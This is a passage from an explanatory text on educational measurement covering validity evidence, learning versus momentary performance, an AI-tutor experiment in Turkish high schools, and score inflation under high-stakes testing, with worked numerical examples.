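The correlation is 0.76 across all eight students but exactly zero among the four who passed (E to H). If the department had admitted only those four, it might have concluded that the exam was useless, even though everyone who passed later did better than everyone who failed.

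The effect is usually milder. If r is the correlation in the full group and selection on the exam score shrinks the scores' standard deviation to a fraction u of its original size, the correlation among those selected is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.60 in the full group, and the admitted students' test scores have half the full group's standard deviation, the correlation among admitted students falls to 0.35. Researchers can reverse the formula for range restriction to estimate the correlation in the full group, provided that the relationship is linear and the scatter around the line is the same at every score. This correction would not have helped with the four students in the table, because a correlation of zero stays zero when corrected. The department would learn more by admitting a few randomly chosen students who scored below the pass mark.

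### Experiments

In all of these checks except the interviews, the teachers mostly compare people or tasks that already differ and may also differ in other ways. In an experiment, the teachers change one thing and see whether the scores change.

Exam designers can first vary a feature that should not affect scores. For example, they can give a random half of the class summaries of studies in plain English and the other half summaries of the same studies in dense academic prose. If the plain-English group scores clearly higher, the exam is partly measuring reading ability. In a removal test, designers instead withhold information that students should need to answer the questions, and scores should fall.

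Finding no difference is weaker evidence. With 60 students in each half and a standard deviation of two points, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 points, so an effect of half a point could go undetected. An effect confined to second-language speakers would be even harder to detect in the class average.

The opposite experiment is to teach the construct and see whether scores rise. The comparison group should learn something else. For example, teachers might teach half of the class to criticise studies and the other half to write clearly. If the writing lessons raise exam scores as much as the lessons on criticism, the exam doesn't measure what the teachers claim. Without a comparison group, a rise in scores is harder to explain. *Introductory Statistics Students' Conceptual Understanding of Study Design and Conclusions* describes a test on unbiased estimation and causation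 that students took before and after a two-and-a-half-week unit. Students in a design like this might improve partly because they are taking the same test again.

The Ugandan trial was much larger, with 120 primary schools. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports that half of the schools, chosen at random, received textbooks and nine lessons on judging claims about medical treatments, while the others taught their usual curriculum. At the end of the term, children answered 24 questions from the Claim Evaluation Tools, two on each of twelve concepts. Guessing would have given an average score of 39%. Children in the control schools averaged 43.1%, and those who had taken the lessons averaged 62.4%.

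Either better judgement or familiarity with the kind of example on the test would produce this rise. The researchers also included two questions on a concept the lessons did not cover, that a treatment may be associated with an outcome without causing it. A year later, 36.4% of the taught children answered both correctly, compared with 27.3% of the others. This suggests that the taught children had learned something more general than the twelve concepts, although a child who had merely become suspicious of all treatment claims might also have done better.

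A year after the lessons, the groups differed little, if at all, in how likely children said they were to find out whether a claim was based on research. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well children can judge a claim when asked than of what they do unprompted. The statistics teachers' argument was also weakest on unprompted behavior.

Even a perfect teaching experiment shows that scores respond to the construct, but not that the differences between students come mainly from it. A course could raise every student's score by three points while their ranking still depended on how fast they read. The teachers therefore also need the plain-English experiment, which can show whether reading affects the scores.

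### A validation study from start to finish

Statistics educators often distinguish between statistical literacy and statistical reasoning, but disagree about where one ends and the other begins. In *Assessing Statistical Literacy and Statistical Reasoning*, Sabbag, Garfield and Zieffler built a test called REALI to find out whether literacy and reasoning are two constructs or one. Literacy questions required students to recall a definition or interpret basic information, such as what a confidence interval estimates. Reasoning questions required them to connect ideas. One was about how the average home price could rise by 20% in a year when the median fell.

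The researchers planned a test of 40 multiple-choice questions, 20 of each kind, across eight topics. They drafted 52 questions and asked four experts to sort them into two groups. The researchers labelled the groups only "Group 1" and "Group 2" so that the experts would rely on the written definitions. At least three of the four experts agreed with the researchers on 35 of the 52 questions.

Experts agreed with the researchers much more on literacy questions than on reasoning questions. Sabbag and colleagues count agreement as moderate to high if at least half of the experts chose the researchers' category. Of the 24 reasoning questions, 16 (67%) met that standard. If four experts each chose by tossing a coin, at least two would agree with the researchers 69% of the time. By this measure, the experts' sorting does not support the reasoning category as a whole.

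Four students then answered 26 of the questions in think-aloud interviews, and the researchers rewrote five that students misread or found confusing. Three of the four were master's students, so the interviews were a limited check on a test meant for introductory courses. The researchers used a pilot with 237 students to choose the final 40 questions, based on how difficult each question was and how well it separated strong from weak students.

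In the main trial, 671 students at 16 colleges and universities took REALI online. They averaged 24 out of 40, and the total score had a reliability of 0.87. The researchers compared a one-factor model with two models that had separate factors for literacy and reasoning. The one-factor model did best on statistical criteria that weigh fit against complexity. In the model that allowed the literacy and reasoning factors to correlate, their correlation was 0.96.

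The study therefore did not settle whether literacy and reasoning are one construct or two, and an instructor has little reason to report them separately from this test. All the questions were multiple-choice and in the same online test, so Campbell and Fiske would suspect that the shared method had raised the correlation. To find out, researchers would have to measure both qualities in a second way, perhaps by interview. Fourteen of the 40 questions also departed from the one-factor model's predictions at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two.

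The researchers' development plan stopped at internal structure. It included no comparison with an independent measure of either quality, no prediction of later performance and no experiment. REALI can therefore support the conclusion that a student with a high total knows more introductory statistics than one with a low total, at least as multiple-choice questions measure it. An instructor would need further evidence to claim that the student could reason about a newspaper article. Other test developers leave similar gaps. *Testing validity inferences for Genetic Drift Inventory scores using Rasch modeling* includes a table of the evidence for a biology test, with "none" entered for relations with independent measures.

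### Can correlations show what a test measures?

Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid only if differences in the attribute it is meant to measure cause differences in the scores, so they would object that no set of correlations could establish validity. Suppose that every statistics course teaches definitions and reasoning together, so that students who know more definitions always reason better too. A test of definitions alone would then correlate with later marks, other tests and teachers' ratings exactly as a test of reasoning would. The two tests would still measure different things, and if a school taught only the definitions, its students could do well on the first test without being able to reason.

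This objection is right about correlations between scores, but the teachers can gather other evidence. They can listen to how students reach their answers, and they can teach definitions to one random group and reasoning to another, which breaks the link between the two skills that made the tests look alike. Messick describes validation as scientific inquiry into what scores mean, and scientists usually rely on more than one kind of observation. Correlations can still rule out some rival explanations. For instance, if exam scores are unrelated to fluency in a varied group of students, fluency is unlikely to explain much of the difference in their scores.

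The teachers can't prove that the exam measures causal judgement, because all of these checks may miss a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. They can still say which rival explanations they tested and how. If their only evidence is a correlation with research methods marks, they should claim only that the exam predicts those marks for students taught the same way as theirs, and check the correlation again when the teaching changes.

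## Telling lasting learning from momentary performance

Suppose the statistics exam has passed these checks, and a student scores ten out of twelve in the last week of the course. Her teachers now know what she can do that week, but they want to know whether she can still do it next autumn, in research methods, with articles that look nothing like the exam summaries.

In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) use "learning" only for relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term retention and transfer (using what was learned on problems unlike those practised). They call what a teacher can observe during or straight after teaching "performance", which can rise and fall for temporary reasons. A single score at the end of a course measures performance, but doesn't show what the student could do before the course or how much she will remember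 after it.

### Practice scores can point the wrong way

Momentary performance and lasting learning don't always rise together, so it isn't safe to treat one as the other. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some did four problems on one shape before moving on to the next, while others did the problems in a mixed order. The first group solved more of the practice problems, but a week later the second group did better. One likely reason is that a student who has just done three problems on one shape doesn't have to work out which formula the fourth one needs.

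Memory experiments show the same pattern. In a 1978 study, people who had studied material repeatedly recalled 50% of it after five minutes, compared with 28% for people who had spent the time testing themselves. Two days later, the figures were 23% and 25%. A teacher who checked after five minutes would have concluded that repeated study worked almost twice as well. Similarly, people physically guided by a trainer through a joystick task did better during training than people who practised alone, but worse six weeks later.

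Learning can also increase when scores don't. In a 1929 experiment, two groups studied lists of words until they could recall every one, and one group then practiced for the same number of trials again. Both groups had perfect scores, so a recall test could not have distinguished them at that point. On tests up to 28 days later, the group that had practiced more remembered more words.

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explained such results in 1992 by distinguishing retrieval strength, which is how easily something comes to mind now, from storage strength, which is how firmly it is connected to the rest of what a person knows. Test scores depend on retrieval strength. In their theory, practice adds less storage strength when retrieval strength is already high, so a student solves the fourth problem on the same shape easily but learns little from it.

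Soderstrom and Bjork point out that difficulties help only if learners can overcome them, so low practice scores aren't necessarily a good sign. A class that gets half of its practice problems wrong may be learning a great deal or may be lost, and the teacher has to test the students later to find out which.

### Four additions to a final exam

The statistics teachers could add four kinds of evidence to the final score, each helping rule out a different explanation for that score.

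| Addition | Explanation it helps to rule out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test in the first week | Students could already judge studies | It takes class time and a second set of summaries of equal difficulty |
| Delayed test, months after the course | Students crammed and soon forgot | Some students will have left, others won't try hard, and the results come too late for the course grade |
| Transfer task, such as a full article | Students memorised a procedure that works only on one-page summaries | It is hard to write and grade, and a student may fail it for unrelated reasons, such as slow reading |
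| Marks in a follow-on course | The teaching prepared students for one exam and little else | It takes a year, and later teaching and effort also affect the marks |

A pre-test shows that students improved, but the teachers need a comparison group to show that the course was the reason. Tests also change what they measure, because recalling something makes it easier to recall later. If the teachers want results at one month and at four, they should split the class in half at random and test one half each time, instead of testing everyone twice.

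Students can retain a faulty procedure as well as a sound one, as Benny did, so a delayed test can't replace a transfer task. A student might also handle an unfamiliar article in June and forget how by October. The teachers' claim requires both retention and transfer, and they could check both with fairly little effort by setting the full-article task in the first week of research methods, before anyone teaches the students anything more.

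### Normalised gain

With a pre-test and a later test, the teachers can subtract one average from the other. But a class that starts at 80% can't gain more than 20 points, however good the teaching. Physics teachers therefore often report the normalised gain, which is the gain achieved divided by the gain possible:

g = (later score − pre-test score) / (100 − pre-test score)

If a class averages 40% before the course and 70% after it, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so g is 0.50. If the average falls to 52% three months later, g falls to 0.20. The later figure is the better one for a claim about learning.

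One advantage of the formula is that random guessing doesn't change g. Suppose students can correctly judge 20% of the summaries before a course and 60% after it, and guess on the rest with a 50% chance of being right. Their scores rise by only 20 points, from 60% to 80%, although their true improvement is 40 points, but g is 0.50 with or without the guesses.

The best-known weakness of normalised gain is that it depends on where students start. If two classes each improve by 15 points, one from 40% to 55% and the other from 80% to 95%, their normalised gains are 0.25 and 0.75. The second teacher looks three times as effective. That would be fair if the last 15 points were three times as hard to gain, but this assumption is built into the formula without evidence. Comparisons between selective universities and others can therefore be badly misleading.

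Strong students can also distort a class's average normalised gain. In a class of two, for example, one student might rise from 20% to 60% (g = 0.50) while the other slips from 90% to 80% (g = −1.00), perhaps because of one unlucky question. The average of their gains is −0.25, but the gain calculated from the class's average score, which rose from 55% to 70%, is 0.33. Anyone who reports normalised gain should therefore say which calculation they used and give the raw scores.

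### Grades now and grades in the next course

Grades in follow-on courses are usually hard to interpret, because strong students may choose the best teachers and weak students may never take the next course. The US Air Force Academy avoids both problems because its registrar randomly assigns students to sections of the core courses, and all students must take the later courses, whatever their major. All professors in a course use the same syllabus and exams. In calculus, each professor also marks one exam question for all students, so a generous professor can't raise the marks of only his own class.

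Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students to compare introductory calculus professors by their students' results in calculus and by the same students' results in later courses that required calculus. Having a professor one standard deviation above average raised a student's results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, whether in calculus or in the later courses.

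However, professors who ranked high for calculus results tended to rank low for later results, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. Student ratings correlated at 0.36 with the ranking for calculus results and −0.31 with the ranking for later results. The professor who came last for later results was sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results. Professors with more than three years of teaching experience did worse than others on calculus results and better on later ones.

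The −0.68 correlation probably overstates the conflict. Carrell and West calculated it from estimates for individual professors that their statistical model had already adjusted. The variances and covariance in the same model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a strong relationship in either direction. The study is therefore good reason for a college not to treat current grades as a measure of lasting learning, but it doesn't prove that professors who raise current grades do harm. In the abstract of an earlier, 2008 version that also covered science professors, Carrell and West more cautiously called student ratings "poor predictors" of results in later courses.

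The reason for the pattern is also uncertain. The professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it covered, while others taught the subject more broadly. Carrell and West also mention the possibility that students who got a disappointing grade in calculus worked harder afterwards. If so, judging calculus professors by their students' later marks credits them with the students' extra effort.

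### Feeling that one has learned

Students may rate teachers by how much they feel they have learned, but this feeling is a poor guide to actual learning. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93% of undergraduates thought that studying in one long session was more effective than spreading the work out, when in fact spreading it out is more effective.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared 149 students' feeling of learning with their test results in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided each course into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each group had a lecture for one topic and active teaching for the other. Both formats used the same handouts, problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while the students filled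 in the answers. In the active class, the students first tried each problem in small groups, and then the instructor gave the solution.

At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. After active teaching, they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after a lecture but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. In later interviews, 15 of 17 students said they had found the active classes disjointed. Many had also felt frustrated or confused, and seem to have taken the effort as a sign that they weren't learning.

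The test was fair to both kinds of teaching because its writer worked only from a list of learning objectives and the instructors never saw it. But students took it before leaving the room, so it measured performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense. The experiment shows that students who go by feeling can misjudge even their immediate performance, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage would have lasted until the final exam.

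Other studies have had mixed results on whether students feel they learn less from active teaching. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with a similar design to the Harvard one, medical students felt that they had learned more from the active sessions. They already had degrees, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. A college can't correct its ratings by assuming that students undervalue active teaching, so it has to test what they learned.

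### Practising with an AI tutor

An AI tutor can raise practice scores without improving what students can do alone, much as the trainer's guidance did in the joystick experiment. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand mathematics pupils at a high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions.

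In each session, pupils first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. The researchers randomly varied whether pupils also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT ("GPT Base"), a version with safeguards ("GPT Tutor"), or no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. The pupils then took an exam without any resources.

| Help during practice | Practice result, compared with no AI | Exam result, compared with no AI |
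|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences, not percentage points. For example, if pupils without AI had averaged 40 out of 100 on both parts, GPT Base users would have averaged about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam. GPT Tutor users would have averaged about 91 in practice and 40 in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues report that pupils with GPT Base often asked for solutions and copied them, yet didn't think they had learned less. The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT Tutor with help from teachers. It gave hints without giving away the answer, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, and its users more often asked for help or attempted the problem themselves. The safeguards removed nearly all of the harm but produced no gain on the exam, even though these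 pupils had done more than twice as well in practice as those without AI. A school that chose a tutor by its practice results would have preferred either chatbot to none, even though GPT Base harmed exam results and GPT Tutor made no difference to them.

The exam came in the same session as the practice, so it measured what pupils could do alone shortly afterwards, not what they would remember months later. The harm might have faded by then, or grown if pupils kept copying. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, which might remove some of the harm, but pupils can also copy a correct solution without learning from it.

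The experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and some later work is consistent with it. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, as part of a growing body of evidence that AI leads students to skip the thinking that produces learning, but notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed and doesn't settle how large the harm is. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared with AI had a better attitude to learning than those who prepared by reading, but designed worse lessons. That study was not fully randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

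In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) report a more favourable result. They randomly assigned 274 people to get hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help with mathematics problems. Only those with ChatGPT's hints gained significantly more than those without help, though the difference between the two kinds of hint was not significant. This doesn't contradict the finding about GPT Base, because a hint leaves the student with work to do and a complete solution may not. It suggests that a tutor that gives hints can sometimes improve learning, although GPT Tutor left it about unchanged.

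*AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* reports that grades in pharmacy courses rose after the college introduced AI tutors restricted to material that instructors had checked. This evidence is weaker because it compares the grades with those of earlier classes, which may have had different students or easier exams. Many of the students also said the tutor had improved their understanding, but the pupils who copied from GPT Base might have said the same.

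*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in AI's effects between short and long interventions or between types of measure. Delayed tests are still needed, because a study can last a whole term but test students on its final day, perhaps while they can use the AI system. To find out what an AI tutor teaches, the statistics teachers would have to let a random half of the class practise with it, then ask everyone to judge a new study without the tutor a month or more later.

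## Keeping scores meaningful when rewards depend on them

Until now, only the students in the statistics course have had a personal reason to want high marks. Suppose the university ties lecturers' pay to the exam results. The lecturers know which kinds of study the exam usually includes, and they can earn more by teaching little else. Within a year or two the exam could become misleading, even though it passed every earlier check and its wording is the same.

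Validity checks made before scores were rewarded go out of date, because rewards change what people practise and therefore how demanding the exam is for them. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) builds on earlier work showing that validity evidence from low-stakes testing is not enough to support using a test to hold schools accountable.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

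In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, warned that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) quotes this warning, now called Campbell's law.

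Campbell's law predicts damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. One of Campbell's examples was judging police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. This improved the police figures but made sentencing less just. In another example, schools in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

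The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about central banks at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Banks had set targets for monetary measures because these had been statistically related to outcomes they cared about. In an account reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures chosen as targets. He proposed, as a humorous aside, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the name now covers several distinct kinds of failure.

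Neither law predicts how large the damage will be. Koretz and Béguin agree with other researchers that Campbell's law alone is no reason to avoid accountability, because a system with distorted scores can still do more good than harm.

### Why effort moves to what is measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a mathematical account of one reason scores can lose their meaning when rewards depend on them. It models an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and applies the model to a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in order to teach the basic skills on the test.

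In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays her a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured results. She puts more effort into basic skills until the bonus for another unit only just makes up for the extra effort. If this leaves her less energy for higher-order thinking, the bonus increases her teaching of basic skills partly by reducing her teaching of higher-order thinking.

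When the test measures basic skills precisely, the best bonus for the school is

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of one more unit on higher-order thinking, and d is the effort on higher-order thinking that the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. Suppose both kinds of effort are worth 1 and the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the teacher gives up a quarter of a unit, the best bonus is 0.75. If she gives up a full unit, the best bonus is zero, even though basic skills are valuable. When the test is noisy, the best bonus is closer to zero because the school has to compensate a cautious teacher for the risk to her pay.

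The result reverses if teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. Then d is negative and the school should pay a larger bonus. Much of the practical argument about performance pay is therefore about whether the two kinds of teaching compete or support each other.

In the extreme case, the teacher cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it. Any bonus, however small, then leads her to spend all her time on what the test measures. If the untested work is essential, a fixed salary is better. But this assumes that teachers will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the school asks. According to MIT Sloan, Holmström repeated the case for fixed pay in his Nobel lecture.

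Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. One teacher could teach basic skills for a bonus, and another could teach higher-order thinking for a salary. This is hard to arrange when one teacher has the same class all day, or when pupils learn both in the same lesson.

At least one of the model's predictions fits what researchers saw in schools. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that when officials judged pupils only on simple skills, teachers did not spend time on higher-order thinking.

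Testing can do this kind of harm even when scores correlate highly with achievement. An article in Education Next, an American education magazine, gives the example of a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. The better schools still get the better scores because all the schools do the same, but every pupil loses three weeks of teaching to activities that build few lasting skills.

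### How scores rise faster than competence

Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the competence they stand for. Suppose a subject consists of ten equally important skills, and the test covers four of them. At first, pupils get 50% of questions right on every skill. Teachers then coach the four tested skills until pupils get 80% right on those, while the other six stay at 50%.

- The average on the test rises from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points.
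- The average on the whole subject rises from 50% to (4 × 80% + 6 × 50%) / 10 = 62%, a gain of 12 points.

The remaining 18 points are inflation, even if pupils have really learned the four skills. Teachers may also have taken the time from teaching the other six skills. If those fall from 50% to 45%, the subject gain shrinks to 9 points. If they fall to 30%, the gain disappears, even though test scores still rise by 30 points.

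Four skills may have been a good sample before the coaching. Koretz and Béguin explain that when little depends on a test, people who do well on one part of a subject usually do well on the rest, so examiners can generalise from a sample. Coaching weakens that link. The same applies to any system optimised for a score, including an AI system.

Teachers and schools can raise scores in several ways, and only some of them raise learning.

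| Response | How it raises scores | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| More teaching | Pupils get extra lessons across the subject | Learning rises, and scores rise with it |
| Reallocation | Teachers move time from untested to tested topics | Pupils learn more of some topics and often less of others |
| Coaching on item quirks | Pupils learn the test's habits | Little or none |
| Excluding weak pupils | The average no longer includes the lowest scores | None, and the excluded pupils may suffer |
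| Altering answers | Staff correct the answer sheets | None |

Reallocation can be good. A school that drops an unimportant topic to spend more time on fractions may be doing what the public wants. Reallocation inflates scores when the neglected topics are part of what people take the scores to mean.

Koretz and Béguin describe coaching in a preparation book for the Massachusetts tenth-grade test. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers, so the book advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil can then answer 10 for a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 without knowing the theorem, but the ratios don't help when the short sides are 4 and 7. Graders' rubrics can have the same effect. One teacher told researchers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

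How officials report scores also matters. If they judge schools by the share of pupils above a pass mark, a teacher can gain most by helping those just below it. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) describes research in which these pupils seemed to make more progress than others on high-stakes tests, but not on low-stakes ones.

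### A district that changed its test

By the late 1980s, researchers had reason to doubt the rising test scores in American schools. A critic named Cannell had pointed out that almost every state claimed to be above average. Outdated national averages could explain part of this, so researchers needed to test the same pupils in a different way.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools. The results below are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the score of a typical American pupil in the seventh month of third grade.

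| Mathematics test | Median school |
|---|---|
| Old test in 1986, its last year of use | 4.25 |
| New test in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| New test in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, given again in 1990 | 3.83 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered as teachers and pupils got used to the new one. Part of the fall came from the new test's more recent and tougher national averages. But by 1990 pupils did about four months worse on the old test than pupils had in 1986. When the researchers scored the old test against newer averages, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months. Among the roughly 750 pupils who took both, the median was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and 16 percentile points lower on the old one.

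The 1986 scores were probably inflated as well, because teachers had been preparing pupils for the old test. That test was a better check in 1990, when nobody had a reason to teach to it. The difference in scores therefore doesn't mean that pupils knew less mathematics in 1990 than in 1986.

Lack of effort on a test that had no consequences was unlikely to explain the 16-percentile-point gap. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils another version of the district's current test a few weeks after the official one, and their scores were within two percentile points of the official results. Changes in the pupil population could not explain the overall decline either, since the share of minority pupils had hardly changed on average.

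The results for reading were less clear. Scores fell by eight months when the new test arrived and barely recovered, yet in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. On a third test, with open-ended questions and other formats, pupils scored lower than on the official test, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading. The researchers had allowed for the harder formats by trying this test in two other districts.

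*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the claim that high stakes cause score inflation, objects that the study does not name the district or the tests. This makes the findings hard for outsiders to verify. But the researchers could get access only by promising secrecy, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk. The findings were also preliminary and covered one grade in one district. They are good evidence that large inflation can happen, but they can't show how common it is.

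### State tests against national tests

Later researchers could study whole states by comparing state test scores with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that schools rarely prepare for. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues report that several studies found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP. These include Koretz and Barron's study of Kentucky and Klein and colleagues' 2000 study of Texas. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. In New York, eighth-grade mathematics scores rose nearly seven times as much on the state test as on NAEP.

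Inflation can also distort comparisons between groups. Several researchers, including Klein and colleagues, found that minority pupils caught up with white pupils more on state tests than on the comparison test. An official who looked only at the state results could wrongly conclude that a policy had made schools fairer.

Defenders of state tests can reasonably reply that NAEP covers different material, so gains need not match. If a state decides to teach more statistics, its own test may show an improvement that NAEP mostly misses. After the federal No Child Left Behind Act made state tests more important, an advisory panel made a similar argument and said that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test. Koretz and Béguin object that many differences between tests, such as question format, are irrelevant to what the public wants to know. If pupils have improved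 only on multiple-choice algebra, reporting that they have improved in algebra is misleading. The panel's rule would also let a tiny NAEP gain confirm an enormous state gain.

### Finding altered answers

A comparison test can't always distinguish coaching from cheating, because both can raise scores on the rewarded test while leaving scores on the comparison test unchanged. In a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating by school staff in Chicago. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the city was the first large urban district to introduce a comprehensive accountability system.

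Jacob and Levitt looked for classes that showed two signs of a teacher correcting pupils' answer sheets. The first was a jump in scores one year followed by a fall the next, since pupils should keep most of what they have really learned. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions.

In a hypothetical class of 25, ten pupils give identical answers to the last six questions. If each answer independently has a 40% chance of matching the shared pattern, a given pupil matches all six with probability 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. Ten such pupils are far too many to be luck. But the answers may not be independent, because the teacher may have taught those topics well or taught everyone the same mistake. Cheating is a more likely explanation if the ten pupils got hard questions right but easy ones wrong, and lost their gains a year later.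 This method will miss a careful cheat who corrects only a few scattered answers.

### Evidence of real gains

Score gains under accountability can include real learning as well as inflation. If a state gain is twice as large as the NAEP gain, half of it also appears on a test that teachers had little reason to coach students for, and if it is six times as large, a sixth of it does. But the NAEP gains might have happened without accountability, so researchers need a comparison group.

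In a 2011 study of No Child Left Behind, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared NAEP trends in states that held schools accountable before the act with trends in states that had to start because of it. They found that the act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores, but they found no similar improvement in reading. Research on earlier accountability programmes was also mixed, with modest gains in some studies and little change in others.

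A government could therefore be right to keep an accountability programme even if the programme's scores are misleading. To decide whether the programme is worthwhile, the government needs to know how much scores rose on a test that the programme has not corrupted, and roughly what schools neglected in order to achieve that gain.

### Making a test harder to coach

Examiners can make narrow preparation less effective by varying the format. A test of linear equations might use graphs one year and written descriptions the next, with slopes going down as well as up. Pupils then gain little from practising only one kind of question. But varying the format makes scores harder to compare from year to year, which is partly why examiners repeat formats. If scores drop after a change, examiners have to work out whether the new format was harder or the pupils knew less.

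Wider sampling makes it riskier to neglect a topic. In the example with ten skills, suppose examiners draw the four tested skills at random each year, after teaching ends. If a teacher has coached four skills, an average of 1.6 of them will be tested, so the expected gain on the test is 12 points, the same as the gain in the subject. But the result now depends more on luck, and in about one year in fourteen the test includes none of the coached skills and the class shows no gain.

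Another way to sample widely is to give pupils different questions, so that together the pupils in a school cover all ten skills. This works well for judging schools, but less well for comparing individual pupils, because they have taken different tests. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, argues that modern standardised tests were never designed to measure the performance of teachers or principals. It may be better to use a stable test to follow pupils' progress and a less predictable one to reward schools.

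Officials can check the main test's results against a separate low-stakes test, such as NAEP, without changing the main test. But Koretz and Béguin list several weaknesses in this approach. NAEP tests only three grades, and not every year. Pupils may not try hard on it, schools may exclude different pupils from the two tests, and the scores are usually on different scales. Officials also have to avoid attaching rewards to the comparison test, or schools will start preparing for it too.

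### Building checks into the test itself

Koretz and Béguin propose putting the check inside the high-stakes test. Examiners keep most questions as they are and add some audit items, designed to show whether success on the main questions reflects the construct. Pupils take both kinds in the same sitting, so differences in effort are less of a problem.

To build an audit item, examiners first decide what the score should mean. Next, they read several years of old tests, rubrics and preparation books to find what recurs and what never appears, then write questions that require the intended competence but break the pattern. If every Pythagoras question has a whole-number answer, the audit item might allow a calculator and use a triangle with short sides of 4 and 7, so that the hypotenuse is about 8.06. Koretz and Béguin call this a style audit item. A content audit item instead covers an important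 topic that the main test leaves out.

Audit items may be harder than the other items, so the difference between scores on the two kinds on one occasion does not measure inflation. To measure inflation, examiners need to know how large the gap was before coaching began. Here are invented results for style audit items.

| | First year | Third year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main items | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
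| Audit items | 52% | 59% | 7 points |

The estimated inflation is 20 − 7 = 13 points. An examiner who saw only the third year would find a gap of 21 points and overestimate the inflation.

Content audit items need one more step, weighting each gain by the share of the subject it covers, because the main items legitimately cover part of the subject. In the ten-skill example, scores rise 30 points on the main items, which test four skills, and don't change on the audit items, which test the other six. The four tested skills make up 40% of the subject, so the gain across the whole subject is 12 points and the other 18 are inflation.

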